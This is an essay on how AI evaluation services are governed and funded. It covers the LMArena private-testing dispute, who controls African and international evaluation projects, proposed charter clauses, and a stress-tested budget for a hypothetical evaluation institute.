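LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge of favouritism, pointing out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. LMArena estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and argued that new votes would soon remove it.

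An 11-point lead raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51.6 percent, which is small but could change the order of closely matched models. If the old and new votes count equally, the advantage left after n fresh votes would be

11 × 3,000 / (3,000 + n).

LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. After 2,000 votes, about 6.6 points of the advantage from testing many versions would remain. Reducing the advantage to one point would take 30,000 fresh votes.

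The two sides' figures for open models' share of the comparisons are close once open-weight models such as Llama are included. LMArena objected to a claim that the share was only 8.8 percent and put it at 40.9 percent. The lower figure counted only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6 percent.

The two sides still disagree more about private scores. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised clearer rules and a list of retired models, but defended its practice of publishing results only for models the public can use. An equal right to unlimited private tests still favours the developers that can afford to build the most versions.

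Singh and colleagues' data end in the month the founders announced the company, so venture funding cannot explain most of what they found. A university project or a charity could make the same mistakes, so it needs written rules on private testing as much as a company does.

### Control of the test and control of the machines

A builder can own a service outright and still depend on somebody else to run it. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published a framework for examining this problem, called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). It divides power into design authority (deciding what to test, how to score the answers and what the results mean) and infrastructure authority (controlling the computers, data, money and access to models).

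Researchers applied PAAI to African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They closely examined 47 of more than 200 possible sources and chose 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, using public documents, and then resolved their disagreements.

| Projects | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of the African participants |
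|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's part in the multilingual government test | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Kenya's part in the later test of agents | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | African teams | Outsiders | Partial |
| InkubaLM | African team | Partly the team | Partial |
| Sunbird, SAfriSenti | African teams | African teams | High |
| Two medical studies led from the US and Spain | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
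| Two critical reviews | African teams | None needed | Over their own analysis only |

Evaluators who controlled only the design of an evaluation were never more than partly independent. For example, Uhura's African-led team translated two tests into six African languages and used them to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The team chose the tests and published the results, but OpenAI supplied free credits and could have stopped. Several co-authors also worked for OpenAI.

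Two African projects worked independently without expensive equipment. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. SAfriSenti's South African researchers used university computers and paid cloud services to study tweets in five languages. They had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited the size of the project.

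Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions produce part of this pattern. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without its own infrastructure can hardly score well. Their classifications also involve judgement. Their rule treats a provider's credits as partial control, yet they place Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which relied heavily on credits, under outside control. If those three were relabelled as partial control, no project would have had full authority over its design while running models on infrastructure wholly outside its control.

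The framework is still useful for inspecting a proposed service, but a high rating does not mean that a project will last. Sunbird's grant counts as its own because the funder can't withdraw it at will. That grant will end, though, as will the other projects' support.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

To see whether the same division occurs in richer countries, Adan and colleagues recorded the roles of all ten members of the international network in its three published joint tests, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States missed the last test, which left 29 records. Seven are blank because the report on the first test names only its three leaders.

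| Institutes | Tests with a recorded role, each | Tests led, each | Tests in which they ran models, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US, Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's part in the design grew after the multilingual test. For the July 2025 test of AI agents, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents needed. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading part of the test. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and with its own scoring rules. Of the four institutes that helped substantially with the design without leading, Kenya was the only one with no record of running a model.

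Canada is a rich country, but its role was similar to Kenya's. It translated and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to study the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of it running a model either. National wealth therefore can't fully explain who ran the tests. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise, and the reports may have left out some of their work.

This division of labour can hide mistakes. In the test of agents, AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of answers, depending on the judging model. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. The records don't show that this lack of control caused the errors, but giving Kenya authority over the Kiswahili scoring would have made them easier to correct.

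### One central body or a network

A single international body would be cheaper to run and would test every model the same way. But it would have one board, one host government and perhaps one main funder, any of which could close it or narrow its work. National bodies know their own languages and can keep working if another closes, but they may duplicate work and produce results that nobody can compare.

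Legal information institutes have a workable compromise in which each controls its own collection but they share some services. AustLII runs WorldLII, a website that searches many institutes' collections together, and AustLII's LawCite tool tracks citations across national borders. The institutes also meet at a conference that AustLII founded in 1997 and members in different countries have hosted since.

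If AustLII closed, BAILII and CanLII would still have their judgments, but they and their readers would lose the shared search until somebody replaced it. An evaluation network should therefore share the cost of its common tools and let more than one member run them.

The international network recommends that evaluators use the same scoring rules when comparing models, but allows them to change prompts and settings when they want to find out the best a model can do. Following this advice, a central team could maintain the software and common scoring rules, while national members write local tasks, choose suitable prompts and check the scoring in their own languages.

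Members would also need to run some tests themselves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first large run cost about $40,000. Five members that each repeated all of it would spend $200,000. If one team ran it once and each of the five repeated a tenth, the total would be

$40,000 + (5 × $4,000) = $60,000.

For 1.5 times the cost of a single run, every member would have its own working access to the models and could check the central team's results.

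### Clauses for a charter

A charity that leaves its staff in a university, as AustLII does, seems the best choice for most builders. It can receive money from many sources and has no shares to sell. The builder could write these clauses into its charter:

1. **Ownership.** The service's name, web address, private questions and records may pass only to a non-profit body with the same purpose, whether the service closes or not.
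2. **Board.** Outside evaluators and users of the results elect most of the directors. Developers elect none, and no funder or host appoints more than one.
3. **Results.** An evaluation committee chooses the tests and approves the findings. The board sets its budget each year but may not change a result.
4. **Private testing.** Each developer may test up to three unreleased versions at a time. The service publishes every score within 90 days, under a code name if necessary.
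5. **Retired models.** The service announces each removal with a reason and applies the same rule to open and closed models.
6. **Members' authority.** Each national member leads at least one group of tests, including its scoring rules.
7. **Members' access.** Each member has its own computing budget and model accounts, under written terms that last several years and include a renewal date.
8. **Languages.** Native speakers check a sample of an AI judge's decisions in each language before the service publishes scores.
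9. **Reuse.** Members may publish separately and may go on using the tests and software they helped to build, even after they leave.

Clauses 4 and 5 adapt Singh and colleagues' recommendations, and clauses 6 to 9 follow from conditions that Adan and colleagues propose for joint tests. The numbers are starting points. A 90-day limit, for example, might be too short for a model that takes a year to develop.

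A charter binds the service but not the developers, so the builder would still have to negotiate model access. The service's members could also rewrite the charter. In Britain and Australia, 75 percent of the votes is normally enough to change a company's constitution. The builder could give an outside charity a veto over changes to the clauses on ownership and the board.

All of this is easiest to arrange before the service has anything valuable to sell. Chatbot Arena went from a new research project to a $600 million valuation in about two years.

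## A worked budget and its stress tests

A charter can stop a board from selling an evaluation service, but the service still needs money to pay its staff. To illustrate the costs, this section uses round numbers to budget for a hypothetical new institute that maintains shared tests, runs them on leading models and publishes the results.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at $200,000 each, including benefits and payroll taxes | $4.0 million |
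| Compute | Rented processors and paid use of models | $1.2 million |
| New test items | 200 questions or tasks at $2,500 each | $0.5 million |
| Legal, security and office costs | A host university provides most of the space | $0.3 million |
| Total | | $6.0 million |

### How the budget compares with real costs

American non-profits file public yearly accounts with the tax authorities. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises METR's filing for 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes such filings, covers FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that researches AI safety and looks for weaknesses in leading models, and EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used test harness.

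| 2024 | Employees | Spending, less any grants shown | Spending per employee | Pay per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 20 | $8.23 million | $410,000 | $204,000 |
| FAR.AI | 22 | $7.14 million | $325,000 | $103,000 |
| EleutherAI | 15 | $2.29 million | $152,000 | $130,000 |
| Invented institute | 20 | $6.0 million | $300,000 | $200,000 |

At these rates, an organisation of 20 people would cost between $3.0 million and $8.2 million a year, so $6.0 million is plausible. The comparison is rough. METR's headcount comes from an undated job advertisement, *Technical Recruiter*, and its pay figure leaves out benefits. The other two headcounts include people who worked for only part of the year, which understates the cost of a full-time job.

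Consultants can also do such work. MLCommons, the consortium that runs speed tests for AI computers, had no employees in 2024 and spent $6.2 million of its $8.2 million on consultants, according to Siviq.

Pay has risen since those filings. If benefits and payroll taxes add a fifth to each salary, $200,000 covers a salary of about $167,000. That is within the $125,000 to $200,000 that Epoch AI has offered an engineer to work on benchmarks, but the range in its job ad *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking* is $200,000 to $300,000. The range in METR's 2026 job ad *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* is $286,000 to $503,000. None of the leaders and best-paid staff in METR's 2024 filing earned as much as $286,000. Paying all 20 people that much would cost $5.72 million before benefits, nearly the institute's whole budget. The institute would have to hire outside the most expensive cities,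 accept less experienced staff, or employ fewer people.

The compute budget would go further on older processors. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for Nvidia's H100 in mid-October: $2.74 an hour in actual deals and $3.53 in advertisements. At the lower price, the institute could rent

$1,200,000 / ($2.74 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 50 processors

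for a full year. At the advertised price it could rent 39. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the same money would rent only 14. It would also pay for 30 runs the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first, which cost about $40,000. Real spending varies enormously. FAR.AI spent $1.93 million on information technology in 2024, while EleutherAI spent $69,450, according to Siviq, perhaps because others donated much of its computing power.

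A budget of $2,500 per test item would pay for good exam questions but not long tasks for agents. Timing three specialists on an eight-hour task, at $100 an hour each, would cost $2,400 before anyone is paid to write the task. METR faced the same problem when it renewed its main set of tasks in January 2026. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

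The last line of the budget, $300,000 for legal, security and office costs, is probably too low. FAR.AI spent about $900,000 on premises, office costs, lawyers and accountants in 2024, although part of this paid for a shared workspace that it runs for other organisations. Security could add to these costs. METR's job advertisement *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers at least $328,000 for one engineer, which is more than the entire line. The $300,000 would suit an institute that stores no unreleased models or dangerous test questions. An institute that needs to protect such material should budget for at least one security specialist.

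### Three ways to raise $6 million

An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests, spending only a small share each year. If the institute spends 4 percent, it needs

$6.0 million / 0.04 = $150 million.

The fund would keep its buying power if, for example, it earned 6.5 percent a year while prices rose by 2.5 percent. But it could have to cut spending if its investments lost a fifth of their value in the first year, because 4 percent of what remained would be only $4.8 million. Raising the money would also be hard, since $150 million is more than six times the $22.7 million that Epoch AI received from its largest donor in October 2026.

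A levy needs no capital, but it does need a law. If AI companies had combined revenue of $60 billion, a levy of 0.01 percent would raise

0.0001 × $60 billion = $6.0 million a year.

The $60 billion is an assumption, and legislators would have to use audited figures to set the actual rate. At the rate used here, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $1 million.

Voluntary donors could provide the money soonest. Suppose six sign up. The largest gives 40 percent ($2.4 million), the second gives 20 percent ($1.2 million), and the other four give 10 percent each ($600,000).

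A concentration index measures how much an organisation depends on a few payers. It is the sum of the squares of each payer's share of the income, and dividing 1 by it gives the effective number of payers, as for AustLII. An index of 1 means that one payer provides everything. For the six donors,

0.4² + 0.2² + (4 × 0.1²) = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24.

That is equivalent to about 4.2 equal payers, since the index for n equal payers is 1/n. A levy on 1,000 equal payers would score 0.001, but a levy on five equal developers would score 0.2, only slightly better than the six donors. The gifts Epoch AI lists for 2026 score about 0.95.

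The index can make income look safer than it is. If the largest donor and one of the smallest both got their money from the same family, they should count as a single payer providing 50 percent of income, which would raise the index from 0.24 to 0.32. The index also ignores how easily a payer can leave. A single gift of $150 million would score 1 even if the donor could not take it back.

| | Endowment | Levy | Six donors |
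|---|---|---|---|
| Money required | $150 million, once | 0.01% of $60 billion, every year | $6.0 million, every year |
| Main threat | Poor investment returns | Legislators repeal it | A large donor leaves |
| If costs rise | The institute needs more capital | Income rises if the industry grows | The institute has to ask each donor for more |

The six donors are the most realistic choice for a new institute, and the stress tests assume that it has chosen them.

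### How much to keep in reserve

The institute aims to hold nine months' spending in reserve, or $4.5 million. BAILII's trustees also aim for nine months. At the end of 2024, EleutherAI's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) would have covered about four months of its spending, MLCommons's almost seven and METR's about eight.

FAR.AI had net assets of $22.5 million, but donors had restricted $14.8 million of this to particular purposes or periods. The remaining $7.7 million would have covered almost 11 months of spending. The institute should count only unrestricted money toward its reserves.

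When an organisation's spending grows, its reserve covers fewer months, even if it loses little money. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* shows that MLCommons spent $2.9 million in 2023 and $8.2 million in 2024. Its net assets fell by only about $357,000, but they went from covering 20 months of spending to less than seven.

A new institute that raised $6.6 million a year and spent $6.0 million would also need seven and a half years to save a reserve of $4.5 million. It should therefore ask its first donors to pay for the reserve as well as the running costs.

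### The largest donor leaves

Losing the largest donor would leave a gap of $2.4 million a year. The reserve would cover it for

$4.5 million / $2.4 million ≈ 1.9 years,

or about 22 months. But that would leave nothing to pay for an orderly closure if the institute failed to find a replacement. If it kept $1.5 million for that purpose, it would have 15 months.

The institute will probably have some warning, such as the donor changing its priorities, losing the employee who championed the grant, or letting the usual date for discussing renewal pass. If the donor hasn't confirmed renewal 12 months before the grant ends, the institute should treat the money as lost. It can then stop hiring and approach other donors while the old grant is still paying salaries.

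The board should also agree in advance on cuts of $1.2 million a year, such as removing three jobs and halving the compute budget. If these took effect six months after the money stopped, the institute would have spent $1.2 million of its reserve by then. The remaining gap would be $1.2 million a year, and the other $1.8 million available would cover it for 18 months. The cuts would give the institute two years to find a new donor instead of 15 months.

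### Compute costs rise by 40 percent a year

If everything else in the budget stayed the same, the institute's costs would rise like this:

| Years after the first budget | Compute | Total spending | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.20 million | $6.00 million | 20% |
| 1 | $1.68 million | $6.48 million | 26% |
| 2 | $2.35 million | $7.15 million | 33% |
| 3 | $3.29 million | $8.09 million | 41% |
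| 4 | $4.61 million | $9.41 million | 49% |
| 5 | $6.45 million | $11.25 million | 57% |

In the fifth year, compute alone would cost more than the institute's entire original budget. A fixed-rate levy could keep up if the industry's revenue grew by about 13.5 percent a year, but a $150 million endowment could not, because the institute would by then be spending 7.5 percent of the original fund.

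Recent prices show that a 40 percent increase in one year is possible. Pan Lingfei, of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Nebius, a company that rents out processors, raised its on-demand prices by about 30 percent on 1 June 2026. Scott (2026) then reported a further increase of 17 to 21 percent from 1 October on four types of processor. A customer affected by both would pay at least

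1.30 × 1.17 ≈ 1.52

times as much as in May. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in early September, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, compared with EconoTimes' figure of $9.52 in late November. The two prices may come from different measures, however.

Five such years in a row are much less likely. Rental prices also fall. One executive told The Information, which Pan cites, that they had recently dropped after doubling in a month or two.

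The institute should track its cost per completed evaluation, since its total bill might rise just because it does more work. If the cost per evaluation rises for two quarters in a row, the institute should act before the next budget. Pan reports that small customers who rent computing power on demand have suffered most from price increases. The institute could protect itself by signing a one-year, fixed-price contract for the computing power it always needs and renting the rest by the hour. A longer contract might leave it paying for outdated processors.

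It could also run fewer tasks. Halving the computing would reduce the first year's bill to $600,000, but if the bill grew by 40 percent a year, it would be back to almost $1.2 million two years later. If compute were capped at 30 percent of spending, the board would have to choose in the second year between raising more money, testing fewer models, and leaving the most expensive tests to a better-funded organisation.

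### A developer withdraws free model use

Suppose one developer gives the institute free use of its models, which would cost $300,000 a year at normal prices. Losing that access would raise the institute's costs by 5 percent. The reserve could cover the increase for years, so the loss would be financially manageable.

Several developers might withdraw at once, perhaps after an unpopular report. METR has received access and free use from five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If five developers each gave the institute free use worth $300,000 a year and all of them stopped, replacing it would cost $1.5 million a year, more than the whole compute budget.

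Before withdrawing, a developer might offer shorter renewals, lower the usage limits or take longer to answer requests. If the institute had enough cash to finish the current round of tests at full price, it could switch to a paid account, run a smaller set of tasks and tell readers what had changed.

Money would not help if the developer closed the institute's account. The institute would have to mark that developer's new models "not assessed" and continue testing other developers' models.

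### The main test suite becomes saturated

METR's best-known test estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new version as "nearly saturated". METR later said in a job advertisement that it expected to have a replacement running within 6 to 18 months.

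When a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can show that the model is very capable but not how capable. The uncertainty in METR's results was an early warning of this problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the likely range was 4.4 times METR's best estimate under the old version of the test. The new version reduced this to 2.3 times.

The institute should start work on a replacement when the best model it has tested solves 70 percent of the tasks, or when the likely range for new models starts to widen. Waiting longer could also cost it funding, since donors and users have less reason to support a test that can't tell the latest models apart.

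A new suite of 160 long tasks at $5,000 each would cost $800,000, more than the $500,000 yearly budget for test items. The institute could pay for the suite by setting aside $150,000 from that budget in each of two years and adding the savings to the third year's full budget. In the meantime, it could report results for the strongest models as minimum values, such as "at least 20 hours", and keep using the old tasks to test weaker ones.

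### What to check each quarter

The limits below are judgements for this example, except the limit on income from AI developers. That limit, 10 percent of revenue, comes from FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*.

| Figure | At the start | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reserves | 9 months' spending | Below 6 months |
| Signed income for the next 12 months | 100% of planned spending | Below 90% |
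| Concentration index | 0.24 | Above 0.30 |
| Income from AI developers | None | Above 10% of revenue |
| Compute's share of spending | 20% | Above 30% |
| Cash to replace free model use | Enough for one round of tests | Less than one round |
| Best model's score on the main suite | Below 50% | Above 70% |

The board should make the cuts it has already agreed on if signed income falls below 90 percent of planned spending, or if reserves fall below six months of spending ($3.0 million). BAILII had a little over five months' spending left at the end of 2024, so it would have met the reserve condition.

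If the institute would still be down to $1.5 million within a year even with those cuts, it should start looking for a merger. It could then offer a partner working tests, trained staff and enough money to pay for the move. The best partner would be a non-profit that already runs some of the institute's tests. The merger agreement should keep the institute's rules on independence, because a larger partner may have donors or clients of its own.

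The board should begin closing the institute when reserves reach $1.5 million, unless a signed grant or merger would keep the institute open. That sum could cover three months' pay for all 20 people ($1.0 million), legal work and the transfer of records ($200,000), several years' storage of the public results ($100,000), and unexpected bills ($200,000). The staff would use the three months to finish or cancel current evaluations, publish the private questions that are safe to release, and hand over the software, web address and remaining questions to the non-profit named in the charter.
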